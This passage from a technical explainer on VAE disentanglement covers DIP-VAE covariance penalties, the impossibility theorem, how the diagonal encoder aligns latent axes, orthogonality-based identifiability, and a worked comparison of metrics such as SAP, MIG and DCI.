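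The same holds at every other angle. If $z_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ and $z_2$ is perpendicular to it, $z_1$ explains $\cos^2\theta$ of the variance of $s_1$ and $\sin^2\theta$ of the variance of $s_2$, and the penalty stays at zero. The freedom grows with the number of factors. A linear code for five factors has 25 coefficients, and an identity covariance matrix imposes 15 conditions (5 variances and 10 covariances). That leaves 10 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of factors that a rotation can mix.

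The penalty is above zero for most of training, but even then it doesn't favour the right axes. When $\lambda_{od}=\lambda_d$, as in the version II settings that Kumar and colleagues used on dSprites, the penalty is proportional to the sum of squared differences between the covariance matrix and the identity, and rotating the code leaves that sum unchanged. Version I usually has $\lambda_d = 10\lambda_{od}$ on dSprites, which is worse because it can favour a code that mixes the dimensions. Suppose two cleanly separated dimensions have means with variances 1.2 and 0.8 and no covariance. The diagonal sum is 0.08. After a 45-degree rotation, both variances are 1 and the covariance has magnitude 0.2, so the diagonal sum is zero and the off-diagonal sum is 0.08. The off-diagonal sum has a tenth of the weight, so the penalty is lower for the mixed code until the variances settle at 1.

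Total correlation does better on this example. The pair $(z_1, z_2)$ fills a diamond, so when $z_1$ is at its maximum of $\sqrt6$, $z_2$ has to be 0. The codes are therefore dependent, with a total correlation of $1-\ln 2$, or about 0.31 nats. Their covariance is zero, and so is the optional third-moment term, because the diamond is symmetric. With Gaussian factors, as in the earlier mix of position and size, even the total correlation is zero.

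### The impossibility theorem

This might suggest that a good enough independence penalty solves the problem whenever the factors aren't Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it doesn't. Their theorem concerns a latent vector $z$ with at least two dimensions and a density that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. For every such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$, from the support of $z$ to itself, with two properties:

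- $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$.
- $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$ is non-zero for all $i$ and $j$ almost everywhere, so a change in any one factor changes every number in the new code.

The proof builds such a map in four steps.

1. Apply to each factor its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which makes each factor a standard Gaussian.
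3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard Gaussians stay independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 does any mixing, and it leaves the distribution unchanged. Suppose size and position are each uniform between 0 and 1, and one image has size 0.9 and position 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree mixture from the opening example turns those into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives the code (0.82, 0.82). If the size increases to 0.95 and the position stays the same, both numbers in the code rise to 0.88. Over the whole dataset, the new code still fills the square evenly instead of forming a diamond, and its total correlation is zero.

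The new code can be paired with a decoder that first undoes $f$ and then draws the image as before. The two models generate identical distributions of images. A method that receives only images, however many, cannot distinguish the two models, and any code it learns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

So no unsupervised method can recover the factors of every generative model with independent factors. This result applies to covariance penalties, total correlation, and any other criterion that depends only on the distribution of the codes. Unsupervised disentanglement may still succeed on a particular dataset because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real data may have structure that a method can use. They conclude that success requires assumptions about the model, so that training settles on particular solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions match the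 true factors.

The theorem also doesn't establish which of the two models is easier to learn. The second decoder has to undo the mixing before it can generate an output, and a network trained by gradient descent may well find the simpler decoder first. The proof covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had reached a related conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from a mixture. The 2019 proof added an explicit construction of a code that mixes every factor into every dimension.

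### Why the diagonal encoder matters

Some trained VAEs align their dimensions with factors far better than a random rotation would, so something in them must favour particular axes. The objective seems unlikely to be the cause. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) shows that the β-VAE objective is invariant to rotations of the latent representation when the prior is an isotropic Gaussian, the usual choice. Rolínek and colleagues prove the same for the ELBO under any rotationally symmetric prior, and trace the alignment to the encoder's diagonal covariance, which people adopted mainly for computational convenience.

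These results are compatible because a rotation also acts on the encoder noise. The objective keeps its value if the whole cloud of codes for an image rotates. Suppose an image's ideal cloud is aligned with the axes, with variance 0.1 in one dimension and 0.5 in the other. After a 45-degree rotation, each dimension has variance 0.3 and their covariance is 0.2 in magnitude. A diagonal encoder can't output that cloud and has to use an axis-aligned one instead.

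Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, gives the cost of this restriction as

$$\Delta = \tfrac12\Big[\sum_a \ln P_{aa} - \ln\det P\Big],$$

where $P$ is the precision matrix (the inverse covariance) of the ideal cloud. In the example, the precisions along the cloud's own axes are 10 and 2. After the rotation both diagonal entries are 6, while the determinant is still 20, so the cost is $\tfrac12\ln(36/20)$, or about 0.29 nats per image. The cost is zero only if the ideal cloud lies along the latent axes, which includes the case of a round cloud.

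The decoder determines which directions the clouds line up with. If we treat the decoder as linear near one image, encoder noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in each dimension $j$ adds an expected squared error of $\sum_j \|c_j\|^2\sigma_j^2$, where $c_j$ is the change in the pixels per unit change in dimension $j$. The vectors $c_j$ are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. The KL term keeps the encoder from making all the noise small, roughly as if it fixed the product of the variances. With two dimensions and that product fixed, the smallest possible error is $2\|c_1\|\|c_2\|\sigma_1\sigma_2$, which is proportional to the product of the column lengths.

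Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with columns $(4,-3,5)$ and $(1,1,-1)$. With $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ held at 1, the smallest possible error is twice the product of the column lengths, $2\sqrt{50\times3}\approx 24.5$. If the latent space is rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, and the rotation that makes them perpendicular lowers the error to 23.2, the minimum over all rotations. This is the minimum because the product of the column lengths is never less than the area of the parallelogram they span, rotating the latent space doesn't change that area, and the two are equal only when the columns are perpendicular.

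Their main theorem extends this to any number of dimensions and allows a different local rotation at each image. Every local minimum of their simplified problem is global and has orthogonal columns. This is close to doing principal component analysis separately around each image.

The theorem assumes squared-error reconstruction, dimensions that are either clearly active or clearly passive, and a decoder that is nearly linear on the scale of the noise. It also allows only the rotations and the noise levels to vary, and takes a logarithm of the noise-induced error that ordinary training doesn't take. It therefore identifies a pressure during training but doesn't guarantee that a trained network ends up with orthogonal columns. A control experiment on dSprites supports the theorem. The distance between the decoder's principal directions and the latent axes, where zero means perfect alignment,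 was 0.76 for β-VAE, 1.73 for the same model with a full covariance matrix in the encoder, and 1.86 for a random decoder.

Perpendicular columns identify the axes only if the columns have different lengths. If two factors change the image equally strongly, any rotation between them leaves the columns perpendicular. Moving a dSprites square one pixel to the right changes about as many pixels as moving it one pixel down, so this mechanism gives the horizontal and vertical axes little advantage over the diagonals.

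"Strongly" here is measured by the reconstruction loss, which is usually computed pixel by pixel. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that this loss defines distances between images, and that disentanglement arises because these distances correlate with the factors in the benchmark datasets, rather than from the regulariser or any special algorithmic choice. This is more compatible with the account of Rolínek's group than it may seem. The diagonal encoder explains why the axes follow the decoder's principal directions, and the match between pixel distances and the chosen factors would explain why those directions sometimes correspond to factors we can name.

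*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) gives a more general treatment. It defines disentanglement as the splitting of the decoder's distribution into one-dimensional factors, one per latent dimension. Allen proves that this is equivalent to two conditions on the decoder, and that under them the factors are identifiable up to their order and sign. Diagonal encoder covariances promote both conditions only in expectation, not necessarily for every image.

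Changing the prior is another way to break the symmetry. Mathieu and colleagues report that simple changes to the prior can improve disentanglement with little or no loss in reconstruction. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports a starker difference on simulated data whose generating parameters did not follow a standard Gaussian. A standard VAE reconstructed the data well but never disentangled the parameters, despite many attempts, whereas a VAE with a learned, hierarchical prior did.

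In *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder*, Yavuz (2025) attributes entangled and redundant dimensions to the diagonal covariance and replaces it with a full covariance built from a matrix that all images share. On the basic version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the agreement between clusters of 16-dimensional codes and digit classes rose from 0.52 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. But rotating the code changes neither the result of clustering by distance nor that of a linear classifier trained on it, so gains on these measures don't show whether single dimensions line up with factors.

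### What a VAE decorrelates without any penalty

The diagonal encoder also limits how much decorrelation an ordinary VAE reaches by itself. Kalinin derives this from the freedom to change the units of the code. Multiply one latent dimension by a constant $a$, mean and noise alike, and let the first layer of the decoder divide by $a$. The reconstruction stays the same and only the KL term changes. For that dimension it becomes

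$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^2(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2) - \log a^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big].$$

At an ideal optimum, rescaling a latent dimension by a factor $a$ cannot lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero at $a=1$. This gives $\mathbb{E}[\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2]=1$. The same argument, applied to adding a constant that the decoder then subtracts, gives $\mathbb{E}[\mu_j]=0$. So every dimension of the aggregate posterior has mean 0 and variance 1 even without a covariance penalty.

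If the encoder can output a full covariance matrix, the same argument applies to rotations and shears and yields $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]=I$, so the covariances between dimensions are also zero. A diagonal encoder can't represent the correlations that a shear introduces, so in that case the argument determines each dimension's variance but not the covariances.

Version II of the covariance penalty targets the same matrix. Its diagonal part pushes the variances of the aggregate posterior to 1, where an ideal VAE already has them. Only its off-diagonal part adds a new constraint. The diagonal part still has a use, because the off-diagonal part creates a reason to shrink the code. Rerunning the rescaling argument with only the off-diagonal part added gives a variance of

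$$1-4\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between dimension $j$ and dimension $i$. If one covariance of 0.1 survives at $\lambda_{od}=5$, the variance falls to 0.8. A diagonal part with $\lambda_d=5$ brings it back to about 0.99.

Version I, however, conflicts with the ideal VAE. If an active dimension has an average noise variance of 0.1, its means should have a variance of 0.9, but Version I sets their target variance to 1.

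These conditions hold at stationary points of ideal training, where the decoder can absorb the rescaling without increasing the loss. A network may not meet them if its training stops early or its weights are penalized. The conditions also don't guarantee that the aggregate posterior is Gaussian, since well-separated clusters can also have mean 0 and variance 1.

The result for full covariances is evidence against the idea that decorrelation leads to disentanglement. An ideal VAE with a full-covariance encoder meets the entire version II target without a penalty, but in the experiment by Rolínek and colleagues, this type of encoder produced axes barely better aligned than those of a random decoder.

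### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

If decorrelation and even independence are not enough, what would be? Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, propose that a factor should be defined by the way it changes the image. Their theorem needs the following:

- The image is an exact function of the factors, $x=f(z)$. The function is real-analytic (near every point it equals its own Taylor series), and two different settings of the factors never give the same image.
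- The factors have orthogonal effects. At every point, $\partial f/\partial z_i$ and $\partial f/\partial z_j$ are perpendicular for $i\neq j$.
- There is no purely joint variation. Take two candidate decoders for the same images. At each point a rotation relates the directions in which the factors of one act to those of the other. If this rotation stays constant to every order when each factor varies alone, it must also stay constant when several vary together.
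- The function stays smooth and invertible up to the extremes of each factor's range. For unbounded factors, this condition applies after rescaling each one to a bounded interval.
- One of two global conditions holds. Either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or they may depend on one another but have bounded ranges in which every combination of values is possible.

Under these conditions, any two models that produce the same distribution of images have the same factors, up to their order and a monotone rescaling of each one.

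The proof rescales both models' factors to fill a cube. The map from one model's factors to the other's is then a smooth invertible map of the cube to itself, so it takes faces to faces and edges to edges. On a face, perpendicularity forces one factor of the first model to correspond to one factor of the second. Along an edge this applies to all the factors, so the rotation between the two models is a constant reordering. At a corner, the rotation therefore doesn't change when any single factor varies. The condition on joint variation rules out any change when several vary together, so the rotation is constant around the corner and, because the functions are analytic, throughout the cube.

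The global condition is needed because orthogonality alone allows several descriptions of the same data. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be given by its distances from two adjacent sides or by its distance and angle from the centre. In both descriptions, changing the two coordinates moves the ball in orthogonal directions. But the second description fails the global condition, because the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the angle and some combinations therefore never occur. The condition also excludes the diamond from the opening example, where an extreme value of $z_1$ allows only one value of $z_2$.

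The restriction on Gaussian factors excludes cases where two of them have equally strong effects and can be rotated into each other undetectably. It is stricter than necessary for a linear decoder, because principal components analysis can separate two Gaussian factors whose effects are orthogonal and differ in strength.

The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, although Simon's group write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". The impossibility theorem is about arbitrary generative models, and the twisted alternatives in its proof generally violate orthogonality. In the earlier example, let the "image" be the pair (size, position). At the point (0.9, 0.5), changing one twisted number and changing the other move the image in directions roughly 130 degrees apart. Orthogonality is therefore the sort of assumption about model and data that Locatello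 and colleagues said was necessary.

Whether the factors people care about satisfy the orthogonality condition remains an open question. Simon and colleagues explicitly treat orthogonality as a definition of what a concept is, not as a property to check in each dataset. This makes the theorem cleaner, but a factor that people can easily name may not fit the definition. Even dSprites is outside the theorem's scope. Shape is a category, so it has no derivative. A square looks the same after every quarter turn, so different rotations give the same image. Moving a heart sideways and rotating it both change pixels along the same outline, and these changes need not be perpendicular.

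The theorem also weakens the case for decorrelation. Under the second global condition the true factors can be correlated, and if they are, a covariance penalty would push training away from the correct code.

### The argument from normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues support their account with a comparison to normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible network that turns data into a code of the same size, which makes it possible to compute the exact probability it gives to each data point. Maximising that probability means minimising the KL divergence of $q(z)$ from the prior, plus a constant, and that divergence is the sum of the total correlation and the dimension-wise KL. A flow's objective therefore penalises total correlation with the same weight as a VAE's, but doesn't penalise mutual information. Ordinary flows still don't generally disentangle their factors. Simon and colleagues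 conclude that pressure towards independence can't fully explain why VAEs do, and that the diagonal encoder accounts for the rest. The argument also applies to DIP-VAE, since its penalty strengthens the pressure that flows already have and doesn't directly encourage orthogonality.

They first tested this on flows, which have no built-in preference for orthogonality. They generated 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or strongly dependent, and mixed them with functions that satisfy the orthogonality condition. They trained 720 flows, 30 for each configuration, half of them with a penalty that is zero only when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are perpendicular. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but only those trained with the penalty recovered the factors reliably, and they did so about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones.

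The table gives averages for six independent factors. Rank correlation is the average match between each factor and its own latent dimension. The mutual information gap measures how much more mutual information the best dimension has with a factor than the second-best dimension does.

| Model | Rank correlation | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, no constraint | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.20 |
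| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Flow with orthogonality penalty | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The second experiment removed β-VAE's preference for orthogonality by replacing the diagonal Gaussian in the encoder with a flow. This more flexible encoder can match the prior better, so it should have helped if independence were what mattered. Instead, all five disentanglement scores, averaged over ten random seeds, fell on both datasets. The mutual information gap dropped from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. The scores vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.071 for β-VAE on dSprites, but the direction agrees with the full-covariance control from Rolínek's group.

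The first experiment used only data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction. Training sometimes got stuck in solutions where the latent space had folded over itself, especially with nine factors. To reduce this, the researchers added a loss term that uses some knowledge of the factors' range. The orthogonality penalty needs the full Jacobian at every step, which takes too much computation for images. The paper's main text gives the flow's prior for independent factors as Gaussian, but its appendix gives it as logistic. The difference matters because the theorem doesn't cover a model with several Gaussian factors.

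### Why aligned axes are not yet separate factors

Even if training produces orthogonal columns and clouds that lie along the axes, a single dimension can still mix two factors. Kalinin shows this with a simplified VAE for data that fall into discrete classes, each with one typical image. The best decoder blends these images wherever the classes' clouds overlap, so the latent space divides into domains separated by narrow walls.

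With a diagonal encoder, the loss depends on the orientation of the walls. In two dimensions, a wall at 45 degrees to the axes adds almost nothing to the loss when the classes barely separate. The increase is 0.281 nats at a moderate separation and approaches $\tfrac12\ln2$, about 0.35 nats, when the separation is strong. An encoder can avoid this increase by placing the classes side by side along one latent axis.

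But that axis may already be in use. Putting the class on a dimension that already encodes something continuous can add less KL than activating a new one. For example, moving along one dimension of a dSprites model could make an ellipse grow, turn into a small heart and grow again. Within each shape, the decoder's columns can still be perpendicular. If shape and size are independent of position, this dimension also has no covariance with the position dimensions, so the covariance penalty does nothing to separate shape from size.

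Kalinin's idealised model assumes one typical image per class and an optimal decoder, and he notes that trained networks may not reach these lowest-loss layouts. The example still makes its point, because it only has to be possible. Alignment with the axes follows from the shape of the encoder's noise and the size of the pixel changes. Tying an axis to a named physical factor requires further information or assumptions, such as labels or known symmetries of the data.

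## What disentanglement metrics measure

Training doesn't guarantee that each latent dimension corresponds to one factor, so researchers check afterwards. They encode several thousand images whose factor values they know and compare the codes with those values. A disentanglement metric condenses this comparison into one number, usually between 0 and 1. All the common metrics need the true factors, so for CelebA researchers have to use its attribute labels instead.

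### Guessing which factor stayed the same

Higgins and colleagues introduced one of the earliest scores together with β-VAE. Most papers call it the β-VAE score, and Kumar and colleagues call it Z-diff. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick one factor at random, say size.
2. Draw two images with the same size and random values for everything else. Encode both and take the absolute difference between their encoder means in each dimension.
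3. Average these differences over a batch of such pairs. Locatello and colleagues used 64. If one dimension encodes size and nothing else, its average is close to zero.
4. Repeat this many times and train a linear classifier to tell from the averaged differences which factor stayed the same. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

A code can score 100% even if it leaves out a factor. Suppose a dSprites code has one dimension each for size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position, but none for shape. When the pairs share a shape, none of the four differences is small, and the classifier can learn to answer "shape" in that case. Kim and Mnih pointed out this flaw and proposed the FactorVAE score to fix it. The score uses batches of images that share one factor value. For each batch, it divides each dimension's variance by that dimension's variance over the whole dataset and records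 only which dimension has the smallest ratio. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to the factor for which it most often had the smallest ratio. In the dSprites example, when the images share a shape, the smallest ratio falls on one of the four dimensions at random. The vote misclassifies all of those batches, so the score is 80%.

Near-perfect scores on the β-VAE metric have repeatedly accompanied unconvincing latent traversals. On dSprites, Kumar and colleagues scored DIP-VAE-I at 98.7 and a β-VAE with β = 60 at only 95.7, but the β-VAE's latent traversals looked better separated, even though it reconstructed every shape as a hazy blob. In *β-VAE Reproducibility*, Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the original β-VAE result of 99.2% on dSprites, which excluded shape and the worse half of the training runs. Excluding shape but keeping all runs, they got a mean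 of 89.1% and a median of 95.2%. With all five factors, the mean fell to 74.5%. A convolutional network did better, often scoring close to 100% without shape and about 90% with it.

Fil and colleagues then looked at traversals from models with almost perfect scores. Generally only two of the five factors looked well learned, and even those might have been entangled. They judged this by eye from a handful of examples, but their baselines also cast doubt on the scores. Principal components analysis, which only decorrelates, averaged 89.0% without shape, level with the β-VAE at β = 4 and ahead of the plain VAE's 82.4%. A high score on dSprites is therefore weak evidence that a VAE has found the factors, since a linear method can also reach one.

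### From a table to a single number

The other common scores start from a table with one row per latent dimension and one column per factor. Each entry measures how strongly that dimension and factor are related. The scores differ in how they fill in the table and how they condense it.

Kumar and colleagues proposed SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability) in the same paper as the covariance penalty. For latent dimension $i$ and factor $y_j$, the entry is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit:

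$$S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_i, y_j)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_j)}.$$

For a categorical factor such as shape, it is the accuracy of a classifier that places thresholds on the latent dimension. Dimensions whose encoder mean barely varies get zeros. For each of the $K$ factors, SAP subtracts the second-largest entry in the column from the largest, then takes the average:

$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\big(S_{(1)j} - S_{(2)j}\big).$$

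Locatello and colleagues instead filled the table with the accuracy of a linear support vector machine for every factor, so their SAP values are not comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues.

The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, has the same structure but uses mutual information, which also picks up relations that aren't linear:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K \frac{I(z_{(1)};y_j) - I(z_{(2)};y_j)}{H(y_j)}.$$

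Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two dimensions that share the most information with factor $y_j$. After division by the factor's entropy $H(y_j)$, a factor contributes 1 if one dimension determines it completely and no other dimension carries information about it. Locatello and colleagues estimate the mutual information by sorting 10,000 codes into 20 bins per dimension.

Chen and colleagues computed MIG from sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the encoder means, and this choice can greatly change the result. In the earlier example, a passive dimension's mean is always one hundredth of an active dimension's mean. Binning ignores scale, so with the means, both dimensions have the same mutual information with every factor, and the gap is zero. In the sampled codes, the passive dimension is almost pure noise, so it barely changes the gap.

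MIG also falls when the code loses information about the factors, however the remaining information is arranged among the latents. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) derives this for linear models with Gaussian variables. As the link between latents and factors weakens, every entry in the mutual information table tends to zero and MIG becomes degenerate. A low MIG can therefore mean that the code is entangled or that it holds almost no information about the factors.

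Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed DCI in 2018, which scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. A predictor, called a probe, learns to predict each factor from all $L$ latent dimensions at once. The table entry $R_{ij}$ records how much the probe relied on dimension $i$ to predict factor $j$, scaled so that each factor's column adds up to 1.

Disentanglement works along the rows. It turns each row into proportions $P_{ij} = R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$ and measures how concentrated they are:

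$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^K P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^L \rho_i D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R_{ik}.$$

A dimension that matters for only one factor has $D_i = 1$, and one that matters equally for all of them has $D_i = 0$. The weights $\rho_i$ make important dimensions count for more. Completeness works down the columns:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^L R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}, \qquad C = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K C_j.$$

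In the DCI metric, completeness is 1 if the probe needs a single dimension for each factor, and informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error. Papers often report only the third DCI score, disentanglement, as *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) does alongside MIG and the FactorVAE score.

Modularity, from Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer, also works along the rows, but on the mutual information table. For each dimension, it adds up the squares of all entries except the largest, divides by $K-1$ times the square of the largest, and subtracts the result from 1. The final score is an unweighted average over dimensions, so a passive dimension, whose estimated mutual information is mostly sampling error, counts as much as an active one.

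### Two codes with the same SAP

Suppose the data have two independent factors, position $s_1$ and size $s_2$, each spread evenly between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$. Model A and Model B each have three latent dimensions.

Model A has one informative dimension, $z_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$, and two passive ones. The informative dimension has an $R^2$ of 0.5 with each factor.

Model B gives size its own dimension, $z_3 = s_2$, and splits position equally over the other two:

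$$z_1 = \frac{s_1+g}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{s_1-g}{\sqrt2}, \qquad g = \frac{\sqrt5}{2}\,(s_1^2-1).$$

Here $g$ is the rescaled square of the position, as in the earlier example of splitting. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend only on position, but each has an $R^2$ of 0.5 with it because $g$ has no linear relation to $s_1$.

For Model A, the SAP gap is $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$ for both factors, so its score is 0.5. For Model B, the gap is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for position and $1 - 0 = 1$ for size, so its average score is also 0.5. The other scores are as follows if the passive dimensions get no importance and modularity counts only informative dimensions.

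| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MIG | about 0.17 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 1 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.68 |
| DCI informativeness (as $R^2$) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Modularity | 0 | 1 |
| β-VAE and FactorVAE scores | 50% | 100% |

DCI disentanglement is zero for Model A because $z_1$ is the only useful dimension for both factors, and its importance is split evenly between them. In Model B, every dimension is useful for only one factor, so the score is 1. If disentanglement means that each dimension responds to one factor, only Model B is disentangled. SAP doesn't distinguish between them because it compares entries within a column, so a dimension's usefulness for another factor doesn't lower the score.

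Model A does score lower on MIG, but only because $z_1$ carries little information about either factor. Replacing size in $z_1$ with random noise of the same spread would leave the gap for position unchanged. A clearer example is dSprites with position and rotation held constant, where one latent dimension takes 18 evenly spaced values, one for each combination of the three shapes and six sizes, and the rest are passive. That dimension determines shape and size completely, and the others carry no information about them. MIG is therefore 1 if the codes are precise enough, but DCI disentanglement is 0 if the probe relies on the dimension equally for both factors.

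SAP and MIG reward having one latent per factor, which is close to what DCI calls completeness, and they do not penalize a latent that carries two factors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this about SAP and add that in many cases a latent would carry two factors because the factors themselves are correlated. They also note that SAP can be low for a good code if two latents follow the same factor. They propose grouping correlated latents before computing the score, and they expect the covariance penalty to make such cases rare. Neither the grouping nor the penalty works for Model B, whose two position dimensions have zero covariance. The covariance penalty of DIP-VAE-I is zero for Model B's encoder means, and that of DIP-VAE-II is zero for Model A.

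SAP also fails to detect the kind of split that the covariance penalty allows, because SAP's $R^2$ and the penalty both measure only linear relations. If Model B used $s_1$ and $g$ themselves as its two position dimensions, the $R^2$ between $g$ and position would be zero, the gap for position would be 1, and SAP would rise from 0.5 to 1, even though position would still occupy two dimensions.

### How far the scores agree

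Locatello and colleagues computed the scores for thousands of trained models and compared the rankings. On dSprites and on versions of it with coloured shapes or a textured background, all the scores were strongly correlated except modularity and, to some extent, an interventional score called IRS. The correlations were mild on the other datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were especially closely correlated with each other, as were MIG and DCI disentanglement.

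Agreement across a large pool can hide big differences between individual models. Locatello and colleagues show two models trained on Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally good:

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE scores twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I on MIG, but the DIP-VAE-I scores higher on DCI disentanglement. By eye, the DIP-VAE-I may be slightly better, because one FactorVAE dimension slightly changes the object's shape when it shouldn't. The scores fit the penalty's expected effect, since the DIP-VAE-I keeps all ten latent dimensions active for only six factors. Some factors are therefore likely to occupy more than one dimension, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement.

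*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar reversal on Shapes3D, with three random seeds per model. DIP-VAE-II, which penalizes covariance, had the highest DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE score (0.996), while β-VAE, which puts more weight on the KL term, had the highest MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224). Which of the two methods looks better therefore depends on the metric.

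To find the source of such disagreements, Locatello and colleagues studied the two steps, filling the table and condensing it into a score, separately. They first filled one table and condensed it in different ways. The MIG, SAP and completeness calculations always agreed closely with one another and less with disentanglement. This difference is hard to see in ordinary comparisons because the models they trained tended towards either one latent per factor or a general mixture, and the two kinds of score agree in both cases.

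Then they kept the calculation fixed and changed how they filled the table. This generally changed the model rankings, by an amount that depended on the dataset. For the best Shapes3D model by DCI disentanglement, object colour and size appeared to be the most entangled pair under tree-based importances, whereas viewing orientation and wall colour did under mutual information. The support vector machine used for SAP produced a long tail of small entries, which they suspect came from chance correlations and poor fits. MIG and SAP were less affected by a change of table than DCI disentanglement and modularity. They still recommend the DCI calculation, ideally on both the tree-based and the mutual information tables.

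These differences matter when someone uses a score to choose a model. When the training settings that did best on one score were used again with a new random seed, the new model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one 81.9% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 62.1% when the new model was evaluated with a different score, compared with about 50% by chance.

Two runs of the same score gave similar rankings with 10,000 labelled images. The rankings were much less stable with 100 images, where the FactorVAE score and IRS were the most stable.

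Papers also use the names loosely. *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) defines disentanglement as the concentration of each factor's predictive power in a single latent, which is completeness in the original framework, and defines completeness as the original disentanglement. It describes SAP as a comparison between the best single latent and a model that uses all of them. To know what a reported score means, a reader has to check the formula and sometimes the code.

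### When a perfect score means the factors have been recovered

A code is identifiable if it recovers the factors up to reordering and rescaling. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) showed in *DCI-ES* when DCI scores establish this. If the code has as many dimensions as there are factors, and disentanglement and completeness are both 1, then every row and column of the importance table has a single non-zero entry, which matches each latent to one factor. If informativeness is also 1 and the probe is linear, the code equals the factors up to order and sign, with everything scaled to variance 1. With a nonlinear probe, each latent is only guaranteed to be an invertible function of its factor. This result requires an invertible, differentiable probe and an importance measure that is zero exactly when the probe ignores a dimension. Measures based on average performance can fail this condition,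 because a dimension that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts can average out to zero.

The result covers only perfect scores. It doesn't say how close to the true factors a code with a disentanglement of 0.9 must be.

Eastwood and colleagues also added two scores, size and explicitness. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of latent dimensions. Explicitness measures how complex a probe must be to recover the factors from the code. They train probes of increasing capacity, such as trees of increasing depth, plot prediction error against capacity, and measure how quickly the error reaches its minimum. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other. For the 45-degree mixture $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, so informativeness and explicitness are 1, but disentanglement is 0.

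On photographs from MPI3D, an ordinary autoencoder with 10 latent dimensions had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. With 500 dimensions, the scores rose to 1.0 and 0.93. Larger codes are easier for a probe to use, but 500 dimensions would be tedious to name.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested scores against codes that they built by hand, so they knew the right answer each time. Besides DCI disentanglement they examined the $R^2$ of a probe and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC matches each factor with a different latent dimension and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. Every score failed in at least one common setting:

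- **Correlated factors.** MCC rose to 0.97 for a code that mixed all the factors. When factors nearly coincide, almost any mixture of them correlates strongly with each one. DCI disentanglement had the opposite problem and fell close to zero for any appreciable mixing, even though the code kept all the information.
- **Missing factors.** With one of ten independent factors left in the code, MCC was still 1, because it only scores matched pairs. The probe's $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of missing factors. The paper is inconsistent about DCI disentanglement, which is perfect in its opening summary and declines steadily in the detailed results.
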